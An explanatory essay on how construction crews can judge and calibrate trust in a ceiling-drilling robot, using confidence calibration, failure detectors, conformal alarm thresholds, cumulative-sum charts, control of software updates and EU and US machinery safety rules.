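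The later paper *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, by Chiou and Jessica Lee, makes the idea more specific by defining responsivity as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. The paper's working criteria include whether the machine promptly alerts people when it lacks what it needs for a task, detects changes in its own capabilities and puts shared goals ahead of local ones. A crew that took this approach would want a robot that stops when the ceiling differs from the plan and lets the pipe fitters say which holes matter most. The crew would judge the robot by how quickly work recovers after a mistake as well as by how many mistakes it makes.

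The critics still see a use for calibration in simpler work. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, writes that the older concept fits tasks where a supervisor mainly has to detect whether something is wrong, and that narrow and broad concepts can coexist. Checking whether holes are in tolerance is very close to such a task. The case for responsivity is stronger for a robot that plans its own sequence of work around three other trades than for one that drills marked points.

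Operators also still need to calibrate their trust in a responsive robot. Even if the robot stops whenever it detects a problem, the operator has to judge how far its continued drilling is a sign that nothing is wrong.

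## Robots that report their own confidence or likely failures

An operator who makes ten checks a shift learns little about the drilling robot, but the robot records images, forces and positions for all 200 holes. Some researchers therefore propose that the robot supply evidence of its own reliability. It could display a confidence figure for each hole, such as a 97% chance that the hole is in tolerance. It could run a failure detector, software that monitors each attempt and warns the operator when the attempt is likely to fail. Or it could prompt the operator to check more, or less, when their behaviour suggests overtrust or distrust.

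### What a confidence figure means

A robot's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the robot succeeds. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this condition as

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

Here C is the confidence the robot reports, and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. So 97% of the holes for which the drilling robot reports 97% confidence should be in tolerance.

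Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, groups attempts by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its success rate, and averages the gaps. A robot can score perfectly on this measure without helping anyone decide which holes to check. If it reports 99% confidence for every hole at site A, where it succeeds 99% of the time, the error is zero. If it still reports 99% at site B, where it succeeds 96% of the time, the error is only three percentage points, although the robot fails four times as often as its reports imply.

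In the earlier example, 10% of the holes near dense steel at site B were bad, compared with 1% in plain concrete. A robot that reported 96% confidence for every hole at the site would be calibrated, but its reports wouldn't help the crew choose which holes to measure. A robot that reported 90% near steel and 99% elsewhere would be equally well calibrated, and the crew could use its reports to make that choice.

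Zollo and Zemel measured calibration in four vision-language-action models, which choose each movement from a set of options and give every option a probability. The researchers used the average probability of the chosen options as the robot's confidence. This figure describes the robot's next movement, not its chance of completing the whole task, so they had to test whether it predicted success.

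The tests used simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with 500 attempts at each set of tasks. For two of the models, OpenVLA and MolmoAct, calibration error tended to be lower where the model failed less often. The other two showed no clear trend, so a more capable robot doesn't necessarily report better-calibrated confidence.

Calibration also changed during the task. It improved until about halfway, as the robot gathered more information, then levelled off or got worse. Zollo and Zemel point out that a robot that has already ruined a task may still give its next movement a high probability. A drilling robot could similarly report high confidence while drilling smoothly in the wrong place.

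Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%, but a drilling robot that follows a digital plan has no instruction to reword. A second correction used the results of past attempts to adjust the confidence separately for each direction of movement. It worked better than a single overall adjustment, in some cases by almost 20%. This correction would suit a drilling robot better, if somebody had measured enough holes to supply the results.

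*SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting failures in the same kind of model, got a less encouraging result when it tested whether similar probabilities could separate OpenVLA's failures from its successes on a set of long simulated tasks. When a randomly chosen failure was compared with a randomly chosen success, the probabilities rated the failure as worse between 44% and 54% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. This is compatible with Zollo and Zemel's result, because a figure can match the average success rate and still fail to pick out the bad attempts. For an operator deciding which holes to measure, picking out the bad attempts matters more than matching the average.

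### Why the figures can fail at a new site

The robot calculates its confidence from the same camera images, and often with the same model, that it uses to aim the drill, so one fault can affect both the confidence score and the aim. If a tilted camera shifts every hole by 17 mm, the image model may still find each mark and report 99% confidence. Chen and colleagues' façade robot accepts a target if the target's confidence score exceeds 0.85. That rule would reject a mark half hidden by dust, but it might accept a stain that looks like a perfect mark.

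Corrections based on past results can also go out of date. Suppose measurements at site A show that holes with a raw score of 0.9 are in tolerance 99% of the time. At site B, the figure might be only 96%, but the display would still show 99%. Zollo and Zemel note that neural networks are especially prone to miscalibration when their task differs from their training. Their tests don't measure how much worse the miscalibration gets, because the tests were run in simulation and mostly in familiar conditions. They estimate that an equivalent study on real robots would take thousands of runs.

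A crew could test the confidence figures at each new site, but they would need to check about 100 holes to tell a true success rate of 99% from one of 96%, as many as they would need without the display. The display saves them that work only if someone has already shown that its figures are accurate in similar conditions.

### Setting an alarm threshold with conformal prediction

A failure detector usually turns its observations into a score that rises when the images look unfamiliar or the movements become erratic. Someone then has to decide how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets this threshold using only successful runs, which helps when failures are rare or dangerous to stage. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a detector called FIPER. With 50 successful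 runs and a 10% limit on false alarms, the simplest version works as follows.

1. Record the highest score in each of the 50 successful runs.
2. Multiply 51 (the 50 runs plus the next one) by 0.9, which gives 45.9, and round up to 46.
3. Put the 50 scores in order and take the 46th smallest as the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm whenever the score in a new run exceeds the threshold.

If the next run also succeeds under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when all the scores are ranked. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five highest, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%. Using the 45th smallest score as the threshold would raise that chance to 6/51, or 11.8%, which is over the limit.

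Stricter limits need more successful runs. A 1% limit needs at least 99. Römer and colleagues had only ten for each of their real-robot tasks, so the lowest possible limit was 1/11, or about 9%. The 9.8% figure is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that a crew might collect. The false-alarm rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so a crew could easily end up with 6% or 14%.

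The method does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures. A detector that produced random scores would still meet the 10% limit, but it would flag only about 10% of the bad holes.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 51 scores is equally likely. Repeated runs under constant conditions satisfy it. A new site breaks it if good holes there tend to get different scores. If glare and dust at site B raise the scores of good holes, a new score is more likely to rank near the top, and false alarms will exceed the limit. A higher error rate alone doesn't break the guarantee, because the guarantee covers only successes. If site B had more bad holes but its good holes scored the same as those at site A, the detector would still flag about 10% of the good ones.

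Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, ran into this problem with a two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. They set thresholds for detecting failures in familiar conditions, then crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or swapped in a cleaning towel in a new colour. Most of the detection methods they compared got worse, and sometimes a method flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. They suggest the robot's successes in the new conditions were often slow or jerky and so looked like failures. The thresholds held up better in simulation, where the camera moved up 10 cm partway through the task.

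Recalibrating took 17 to 20 successful runs in each new setting. The robot succeeded in only 58% of its attempts to fold the crumpled towel, so 17 successful runs would have taken about 29 attempts.

Recalibration seems to take much less work for a drilling robot. At site B, getting 50 good holes would take about 52 attempts, which means a quarter of a shift of drilling and less than an hour of measuring. But the ten holes drilled from one position may resemble each other, so it would be better to measure one hole from each of 50 positions, which would take two and a half shifts. The crew would also have to recalibrate whenever the lighting or the software changed enough to alter the scores of good holes. Someone has to measure the holes, because otherwise a few bad ones would count as successes and raise the threshold.

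### How many failures recent detectors catch

FIPER combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. To compute it, Römer and colleagues train one neural network to imitate another on images from successful runs, and the networks' outputs differ more on images unlike those. The second measures how scattered the robot's possible next movements are when many are sampled from its policy. FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores are high over a short period, because a robot can often handle an unfamiliar scene.

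Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks with blocks and other objects, and on two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair into place. With a sensitive threshold, it caught 91% of failures but flagged 35% of successful runs. With a stricter conformal threshold, it caught 72% and flagged 16%. Both false-alarm rates exceeded the limits the researchers had set, which ranged from 1% to 10%. The sensitive threshold carries no guarantee, and the stricter one's guarantee doesn't apply in deliberately changed conditions, where most of the test runs took place. Raising an alarm when either score was high caught at least 93% of failures but flagged more than half of the successful runs.

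The sensitive threshold also gave correct alarms earlier, on average 30% of the way through the time allowed for the task, compared with 47% for the stricter threshold. A drilling robot can stop and avoid a bad hole if the warning comes before the bit touches the ceiling. After that, the crew can only use the warning to decide where to measure.

In busy surroundings, much of what looks unusual is harmless. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) report that their detector flagged stray screws on the workbench and a person walking past in the background as abnormal. They added a second stage, in which a model that interprets both images and text compares the scene with a demonstration and assesses whether the difference matters. In tests on real robots that included soldering, the full system caught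 85.8% of failures and raised false alarms on 25.2% of the observations without a failure.

Those rates are per observation, not per task, so they aren't directly comparable with FIPER's. But people walk past a drilling robot all day, and a false alarm on one observation in four would probably be intolerable unless the software waited for several alarms in a row. Rolland and colleagues also warn that the method's tolerance of small changes can make it less sensitive to fine misalignments, and a hole 12 mm from its mark is that kind of error.

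The detector in *SAFE* reads signals inside the robot's own model and learns from both failures and successes. On simulated tasks left out of its training, it scored 77% to 78% on average at separating failures from successes, where guessing would score 50%. On the tasks it had trained on, it scored 81% to 82%. Its need for failures is a drawback when a robot seldom fails, since collecting 100 bad holes at site A would mean measuring about 10,000 holes.

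None of these studies tested a drilling robot, and the robots they tested failed far more often. The detection rates are therefore a rough guide to what current methods can do, and may not apply to errors of a few millimetres.

### How drift changes the meaning of an alarm

Suppose the drilling robot has a detector that catches 80% of bad holes and flags 10% of good ones. At site A, an average shift has 2 bad holes and 198 good ones, so the detector flags 1.6 bad holes and 19.8 good ones. Only 7% of its alarms are right. At site B, it flags 6.4 of the 8 bad holes and 19.2 of the 192 good ones, so 25% of its alarms are right.

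The detector works equally well at both sites, but an alarm is more than three times as likely to be right at site B as at site A. An operator who learned at A that alarms are nearly always false would take them too lightly at B. The change would be hard to notice from the number of alarms, which rises only from about 21 a shift to about 26. Holes without an alarm are also more likely to be bad at site B, where about 0.9% of them are, compared with about 0.2% at site A.

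An alarm that is right only 7% of the time can still be worth acting on. With the earlier times for checks and rework, checking a hole saves time on average when the chance that it is bad exceeds 1.7%. At both sites, flagged holes are above that threshold and the rest are below it. The next table shows the time lost per shift if the operator measures only the flagged holes. It uses FIPER's detection rates for comparison, although they come from very different tasks.

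| Detector | Alarms that are right, site A | Alarms that are right, site B | Checks and expected rework, site A | Checks and expected rework, site B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, flags 10% of good holes | 7% | 25% | 45 minutes | 122 minutes |
| Catches 72%, flags 16% (Römer and colleagues, stricter) | 4% | 16% | 67 minutes | 171 minutes |
| Catches 91%, flags 35% (Römer and colleagues, sensitive) | 3% | 10% | 82 minutes | 118 minutes |
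| No detector | – | – | 120 minutes (check none) | 200 minutes (check all) |

All three detectors save time at both sites. FIPER's stricter setting is better at site A and its sensitive setting is better at site B, so choosing between them requires some idea of the error rate, which the operator does not have.

These time savings disappear if the operator ignores every alarm. At site A, 93% of the first detector's alarms are false, and Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse.

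Checking the flagged holes could also reveal drift much sooner than random checks do. If the operator knows that 7% of alarms are correct when the error rate is 1% and 25% when it is 4%, the sequential test described earlier needs about 18 checked alarms on average to recognise site B's rate. That takes less than a shift, whereas ten random checks a day would take ten shifts. This assumes that the detector performs the same at both sites. If glare at site B doubled the detector's false alarms, only 14% of alarms there would be correct, and the operator couldn't easily tell whether the robot or the detector had changed.

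Some drift would not change the number of alarms. Suppose a tilted camera causes six extra bad holes a shift, and the detector does not distinguish them from good holes, so it flags 10% of them by chance, the same rate as for good holes. The total would stay at 21.4 alarms a shift, but nearly six bad holes a shift would get through without an alarm, up from 0.4.

### Prompts that respond to the operator

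Every operator gets the same confidence figures and alarms, whether or not they already trust the robot too much. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) describes cues that Okamura and Yamada designed to appear only when somebody relied on a system while its current accuracy was low, or did not rely on it while its accuracy was high. In a pothole-spotting task, people who received these cues did better than people who saw continuous information about the system's performance.

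On a drilling robot, such a cue might appear when the operator has drilled 100 holes at site B without measuring any. The software could identify this as a mistake only if it had data showing that the error rate had risen to 4%. If it were still using 1%, it would give no cue, or would even prompt a careful operator to check less. The design works best in an experiment, where the researchers set the accuracy themselves. The software could also misclassify an operator as trusting the robot when they simply lacked time to measure.

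Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust and found mixed results. Confidence displays and reliability updates helped in some experiments. In others, uncertainty information increased people's workload, or led to overtrust when the cues were unreliable. Updated reliability information worked better than a fixed figure, which is encouraging for a robot whose error rate changes.

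People in one experiment in the review received false information about a system's reliability, but they soon disregarded it and relied on what they saw. A drilling operator would find that much harder. If the display read 99% at site B, ten checks would find no bad holes about two times in three, and the operator would then have no reason to doubt the display.

The review also found that most researchers used a weak measure of success, concluding that trust was calibrated if people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. An operator who expects two bad holes a shift at site A and three at site B would pass if the robot does worse at site B, even if both estimates are far too low. None of the 96 papers reported a field study.

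In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) adapted an AI system's help to the trust that people reported. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases, both with advice from a simulated AI. After each of 30 problems, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

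The system gave reasons its advice might be right when trust was low, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Short forced pauses also reduced over-reliance but didn't help people who relied on the AI too little.

The method responds to high trust whether or not that trust is warranted. At site A, where leaving the holes unchecked is reasonable, it would still warn a trusting operator to be careful. Unlike a general warning, though, a specific reason such as a half-hidden drilling mark could help the operator decide which holes to measure.

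The system also needs an estimate of how much the operator trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from how people interacted with the AI, but couldn't reliably identify moments of high or low trust, so they had to ask people directly. If a rating took five seconds, asking after every hole would take about 17 minutes a shift. Asking once a shift would be more realistic.

### Using alarms on a noisy, busy site

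The experiments described here were done in laboratories, in simulation or on screens, so it is partly a matter of judgement how well these displays would work on a building site. An operator wearing ear protection may miss a sound, and one steering the robot round a stack of ducts may miss a message on the tablet. The robot could stop and wait whenever the detector raises an alarm, but at site A that would cause about 20 needless stops a shift.

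Most drilling errors don't need an immediate response, because a misplaced hole does little harm until somebody installs an anchor or hangs a pipe from it, which may be days later. The robot could therefore mark flagged holes on the ceiling plan instead of sounding an alarm for each one, and the operator or a colleague could measure all 21 to 26 of them at the end of the shift. This avoids most of the problems with noise and interruptions, and it fits the finding that people catch more failures when checking is their only task. The drawback is that nobody can stop the robot before it drills a bad hole.

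Errors that could injure someone need a faster response than any person can give. In *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, Wen (2026) studied 126 recorded incidents and near misses involving humanoid robots and found that in about 73% of the accidents, two or more warning signs overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Wen proposes that the robot estimate the risk from such signs and become more cautious by itself, but demonstrated the method only in a simulated case. Wen uses "trust" to mean the robot's confidence in its own safety, not the operator's trust in the robot. A drilling robot that senses a live cable should likewise stop at once, without waiting for the operator to read a warning.

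An operator would find it hard to use a stream of 200 confidence figures, nearly all above 90%. Sorting them would help. An operator with time for only ten checks could measure the ten holes with the lowest confidence, or ten that the detector flagged. With the detector that catches 80% of bad holes, ten flagged holes at site B would include 2.5 bad ones on average, compared with 0.4 in ten random holes.

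The operator would have to remember that these holes are not typical. After finding two or three bad ones in ten, the operator could conclude that a quarter of the ceiling is wrong when the true figure is 4%, and lose far too much trust in the robot. Some random checks are also necessary, because only they can catch errors that look normal to the detector. If the operator splits the ten checks evenly, the five flagged holes at site B would still include more than one bad hole on average, and the five random ones would give the crew some chance of noticing a tilted camera.

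## Site trials, inspection and control of software updates

When something such as a tilted camera throws off the robot's aim, even a good failure detector can miss the resulting errors. A contractor can learn the error rate more reliably by having someone, not necessarily the operator, measure holes. That person could measure a full set when the robot arrives, then check a random few each shift, and repeat the full set whenever the software or the material changes. The operator could then start work with a measured error rate instead of inferring one from experience.

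### A trial on arrival

In the trial, a surveyor measures every hole from the robot's first shift and sorts the results by type of hole. One fully measured shift is almost enough to tell a 1% error rate from a 4% one, but the crew needs the results by type to see where the errors are. A typical result at site B would be 1 bad hole among the 133 in plain concrete and 7 among the 67 near dense steel. Those counts are compatible with true error rates of about 0.1% to 4% in plain concrete and 5% to 20% near steel. Both ranges are wide, but they differ enough for the crew to know where to measure on the second day.

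The trial takes 200 minutes at a minute per hole. At site A, that is 80 minutes more than the rework it prevents on average. At site B, the trial saves a net 280 minutes in the first shift alone. If the job lasts only one shift, the trial is worthwhile if the chance that a new site resembles B is above about 22%.

On a ten-shift job, the trial also helps with the other nine shifts. After the trial, a crew at site B that measures only the holes near steel loses 147 minutes a shift, compared with 480 if it checked none. The trial is therefore worth doing even if only one site in 40 is like B.

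### Random checks afterwards

After the trial, somebody should keep checking a few holes each shift in case the error rate changes. They should choose the holes at random from the drilling plan, after the robot has finished them.

Checking only the holes that are easiest to reach can give a badly wrong estimate of the error rate. Suppose a quarter of the ceiling is poorly lit and 13% of the holes there are bad, compared with 1% elsewhere. The overall error rate is 4%, but an operator who checks only near the work lamps will keep finding a rate of about 1%.

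The contractor can also use these checks to show the operator good results as well as bad ones, for example with a notice that 98 of the last 100 holes were within tolerance.

### A cumulative-sum chart

The crew can use a cumulative-sum chart to decide when to act on these checks. It uses the running score from the sequential test described earlier, but the score never falls below zero. In a chart designed to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 4%, each good hole lowers the score by 0.031 and each bad one raises it by 1.39. The crew investigates when the score reaches an alarm limit.

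In an example with a limit of 4, the first 12 checks are good, so the score stays at zero, and the 13th is bad, which raises it to 1.39. Twenty good holes bring it down to 0.77, and another bad one raises it to 2.16. After ten more good holes and a bad one, it stands at 3.24. Fifteen good holes lower it to 2.77, and the next bad hole raises it to 4.16, which sets off the alarm at the 61st check. A crew could keep this chart on paper in whole numbers by adding 45 for each bad hole, subtracting 1 for each good one and stopping at 130.

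*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, describes choosing the limit as balancing two averages: the number of observations before a false alarm and the number needed to detect a real change. For the drilling robot, with ten checks a shift and a score that starts at zero, these averages are as follows.

| Alarm limit | Checks before a false alarm at 1% | Shifts | Checks to detect 4% | Shifts |
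|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 520 | 52 | 62 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,770 | 177 | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 500 | 137 | 14 |
| 5 | 14,100 | 1,410 | 175 | 18 |

Raising the limit by one makes false alarms nearly three times rarer but delays detection by about 38 checks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time a false alarm wastes. Suppose the error rate rises to 4% once every 200 shifts, and each shift of delay loses 280 minutes. If the crew responds to an alarm by measuring every hole for one shift, a false alarm wastes only 80 minutes, and a limit of 2 is the best of the four. If the crew has to stop the robot and call a technician, which might waste 1,000 minutes, a limit of 3 is better.

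Hospitals have used charts like this to monitor deaths after surgery. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend a version that adjusts for each patient's risk, because in simulations it detected changes in the rate of bad outcomes much better than a simpler running display did. They also warn that adding up results over a period before judging them can delay detection, which is a drawback of the monthly quality report.

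Hospitals also tend to set stricter limits than a drilling crew would need. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) gives the example of a hospital that performs one operation a day and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. A contractor applying the same rule to ten checks a shift over 250 shifts would need a limit of about 6.2. With that limit, the contractor would take about 22 shifts on average to recognise site B's error rate, which is too slow for a two-week job.

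The right limit also depends on how many checks a site makes. With a limit of 4, a site that makes ten checks a shift gets a false alarm about every 500 shifts, while a site that measures all 200 holes gets one about every 25. The site that measures every hole can use a limit of 5, which gives a false alarm every 71 shifts and still detects a 4% error rate within a shift. Hospitals have the same problem, and *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* stresses that comparisons between hospitals should allow for how many patients each one treats.

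A change in the mix of work can also make the chart misleading. Moving from plain concrete to a ceiling with site B's share of difficult holes would set off the alarm even if the robot handled each kind of hole as well as before. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart-surgery data and found that a changing mix of patients had a considerable effect on false alarms.

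The remedy is to score each hole against the error rate expected for its type. Take a chart designed to detect a fourfold rise in the odds of a bad hole. In plain concrete, where 1% of holes are normally bad, a bad hole adds 1.36 to the chart's running total and a good one subtracts 0.03. Near dense steel, where 10% are normally bad, a bad hole adds 1.12 and a good one subtracts 0.26. It therefore takes 46 good holes to cancel a bad one in plain concrete, but only about four near dense steel. The arrival trial supplies the expected rates, although a single shift gives only rough estimates.

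The crew can run a second chart to detect improvement. Without it, a repaired camera might go unnoticed, and the operator would have little reason to trust the robot again.

### Records from several sites

A contractor with robots on many sites can use its past results to judge a new one. How much weight they deserve depends on how much the sites differ. Suppose the records show an average error rate of 1.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points between sites. By a standard formula, this history counts for as much as about 108 holes measured at the new site. If the first 100 holes there include 4 bad ones, the combined estimate is

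(108 × 0.016 + 4)/(108 + 100) = 2.8%

If past sites had varied only half as much, their record would carry as much weight as about 436 holes, and the same four bad holes would give an estimate of 2.0%. The record should therefore count for less when a learned robot's error rate changes a lot from site to site, but it is still useful on the first morning, before anyone has measured anything.

Each entry should include the site, machine, software version, type of hole, material and why the surveyor measured that hole. Holes flagged by a failure detector are bad more often than randomly chosen ones, so a record that mixed the two would make the robot look worse than it is.

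### Updates that move the errors

A software update can make a robot more accurate overall and still make the work worse if it introduces errors where the crew has stopped checking. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned that the system's advice about elderly patients is reliable. An update then raises its accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors for elderly patients, and the doctor keeps following its advice.

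In an experiment testing the idea, online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the correct answer worked out and gain nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer would earn nothing on average. A worker who learned exactly which objects Marvin misjudged, such as blue squares, could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

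Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so Marvin still failed on small blue squares but now judged large ones correctly. This improved their scores. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had judged correctly, and they did worse than workers whose Marvin never improved, because they had to learn the pattern again.

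This is good evidence that overall accuracy poorly predicts how well people will work with an updated system. But the workers saw the result of every choice, and Marvin's errors followed a simple rule about colour, size and shape. The workers' scores stabilised again before the game ended. A drilling operator who makes ten checks a shift would need much longer to discover that the errors now occurred in different cases.

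Suppose the crew at site B measures only the holes near dense steel. An update cuts the error rate there from 10% to 2% but raises it in plain concrete from 1% to 3%. The robot now drills 5.3 bad holes a shift instead of 8. But the crew's expected loss rises from 147 to 306 minutes a shift, because about four bad holes in plain concrete now go unmeasured. At the new error rates, the crew should measure every hole, which would take 200 minutes.

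Bansal and colleagues also propose a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. When they retrained simple prediction models on 5,000 examples instead of 200, the new models were more accurate, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Penalizing new errors during training improved compatibility. The first gains reduced accuracy only slightly, and further gains reduced it more.

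The score is less informative for a robot that rarely fails. In the example above, it would be at least 97% even if every error after the update were new. A developer would do better to report the error rate before and after the update for each type of hole.

*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the approach by fitting each update to an individual user's experience. On one dataset, choosing the best version for each user improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 12.7% on average, but the gain varied widely between users. Personalized updates seem a poor fit for building sites, where operators change shifts and a contractor wants every robot with the same version number to behave alike.

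More recently, Anthis and colleagues have suggested that people's reliance on a system depends partly on how clearly they see where it works and where it fails, not only on whether they would expect its failures. They point out that users rely on calculators without hesitation, though calculators are nothing like people. If this is right, an update that moves errors to a surprising place may do little harm as long as someone tells the operator where the errors now occur.

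### A fresh trial after each change

A contractor can start testing an update before the robot drills anything. If the robot keeps its camera images, a developer can run the old and new software on the same images and compare where each would aim. Suppose the two versions disagree about 30 of 4,000 recorded holes. A person could look at those 30 images in about an hour and would notice if most of them came from one kind of ceiling.

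This comparison covers only the aiming software, so the crew still has to drill and measure to detect a change in how the robot responds to resistance from the concrete. It makes sense to update one robot first, repeat the arrival trial with it, and keep the old version available in case the results are worse. The crew should then restart the cumulative-sum chart with the new expected error rates.

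The trial after a change of material can be smaller if the change affects only some of the holes. A new type of ceiling panel in one corridor is a reason to measure the holes there, while a software update could affect any hole in the building.

### What the safety rules require

Standards and laws on robots deal mainly with injury. A new edition of the main international standard, ISO 10218, came out in February 2025. According to ISO (2025), the changes to Part 1, which covers the robot itself, include new cybersecurity requirements, a division of robots into two classes and a test of the maximum force that a robot in the lower class can exert. ISO describes Part 2 as covering the integration of robots into applications, including their commissioning, operation and maintenance. The standard is for workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults, which seems to include closed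 building sites.

In Europe, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Several of its provisions concern machines that learn or receive new software:

- Safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning must go through one of the assessment procedures reserved for the highest-risk categories, and so must machines with such systems built in.
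- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning.
- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any changes to its software.

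The assessment rule covers a learned system only if it performs a safety function. A model that stops the arm when a person comes near could qualify, but one that only finds drilling marks would not. The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that was trained in the factory but no longer changes on site.

An update can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain extra protection. An update that makes a robot drill fewer bad holes in one kind of concrete but more in another would probably not meet this definition, even if it caused a lot of rework.

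The European Union amended these rules in July 2026. Machinery is now largely outside the direct scope of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment did not postpone the machinery regulation. Northern Ireland also follows the regulation, and its Assembly still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

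The United States has no equivalent law. *Robotics*, a guide from the federal workplace-safety agency OSHA, states that the agency has no specific standards for the robotics industry. It refers employers to general-industry rules, such as those on machine guarding and the control of hazardous energy. The guide lists none of OSHA's separate rules for construction.

American employers can also follow R15.06, the national version of ISO 10218. The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026) explains that the 2025 edition adds a third part, which the ISO standard lacks, for companies that use robots. OSHA's guide still listed the 2012 edition in August 2026.

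R15.06 is voluntary, but Mehta (2025) notes that it falls under OSHA's General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. OSHA's technical manual also has a chapter on robots. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* says the chapter isn't a rule, but that OSHA may use it as a basis for citing an employer.

### Preventing injuries and bad holes

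Protection against injury should not depend on what the operator believes about the robot. ISO 10218 includes limits on the force a robot can apply and systems that monitor its speed and its distance from people. A worker who trusts the robot completely and stands too close should get the same protection as one who keeps well away. The European Union's machinery regulation similarly requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation do not lead to hazardous situations.

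The regulation requires manufacturers to first design hazards out or reduce them, then add protective measures, and only then tell users about the remaining risks. Trust still matters for those risks, because a worker who ignores a warning to wear eye protection can get concrete dust in their eyes.

A robot could meet all these safety requirements and still put 4% of its holes in the wrong place. The force limit is the same whether a hole is 2 mm or 12 mm from its mark. The crew still has to decide which holes to measure, and without trials and random checks it will decide largely on trust.

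One of the regulation's ergonomic principles, relevant to both kinds of risk, is that designers should avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Measuring ten randomly chosen holes at the end of the shift avoids the lengthy concentration needed to watch a reliable robot for eight hours in case it misses a mark.

### Costs and objections

Inspection may take longer than the one minute per hole assumed so far. If the surveyor has to move a lift under each hole, a check could easily take three minutes. Measuring every hole would then save time only at error rates above 5%, up from 1.7%, so it would no longer save time even at site B. Ten random checks would take half an hour per shift.

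Robots may eventually make checks cheaper. Stanton reports that McLaren's site-inspection robots will also produce three-dimensional scans, and that the company expects to find installation problems earlier. A contractor would need to compare such scans with measurements from a tape measure or a surveyor's instrument before using them to judge a 10 mm tolerance.

On a small job, there may be nothing left to inspect after the trial. If the robot drills only 40 holes, measuring them all takes 40 minutes, while leaving them unchecked would lose 24 minutes on average at a 1% error rate or 96 minutes at 4%. A chart can't distinguish between these error rates in time, so the contractor has to rely on records from similar jobs or measure every hole. A firm that does only small jobs with one robot will build such records slowly and would benefit most from sharing them with others.

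Sharing results raises the question of who owns them. A manufacturer needs results from many customers to find a faulty update, but a contractor may not want to hand over a client's building plans, or a record of bad holes that could be used against it in a dispute over rework. The contractor could share only the number of holes measured, the number out of tolerance, the type of hole, the material and the software version. The hire contract could specify this before the robot arrives, when neither party knows whether the results will count against it.

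Workers have reason to object if managers use the same records to judge them. The robots in Frankfurt log the time and position of every hole, which also shows when the operator took a break. The regulation requires machines to keep logs of safety-software versions for five years and, if their behaviour is self-evolving, data on safety-related decisions for one year. Both are to be kept "exclusively" to show authorities that the machine complies, but this restriction doesn't extend to an ordinary drilling log.

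Monitoring workers could also spoil the data. If operators expect blame for bad holes and record only half of those they find, a true error rate of 4% looks like 2%. With an alarm limit of 4 and ten checks a shift, the chart would take 58 shifts on average to raise the alarm, instead of 14. A contractor could reduce this risk by having someone other than the operator measure the holes, leaving operators' names out of the quality record, and agreeing with the crew in advance that nobody will use the record for discipline.
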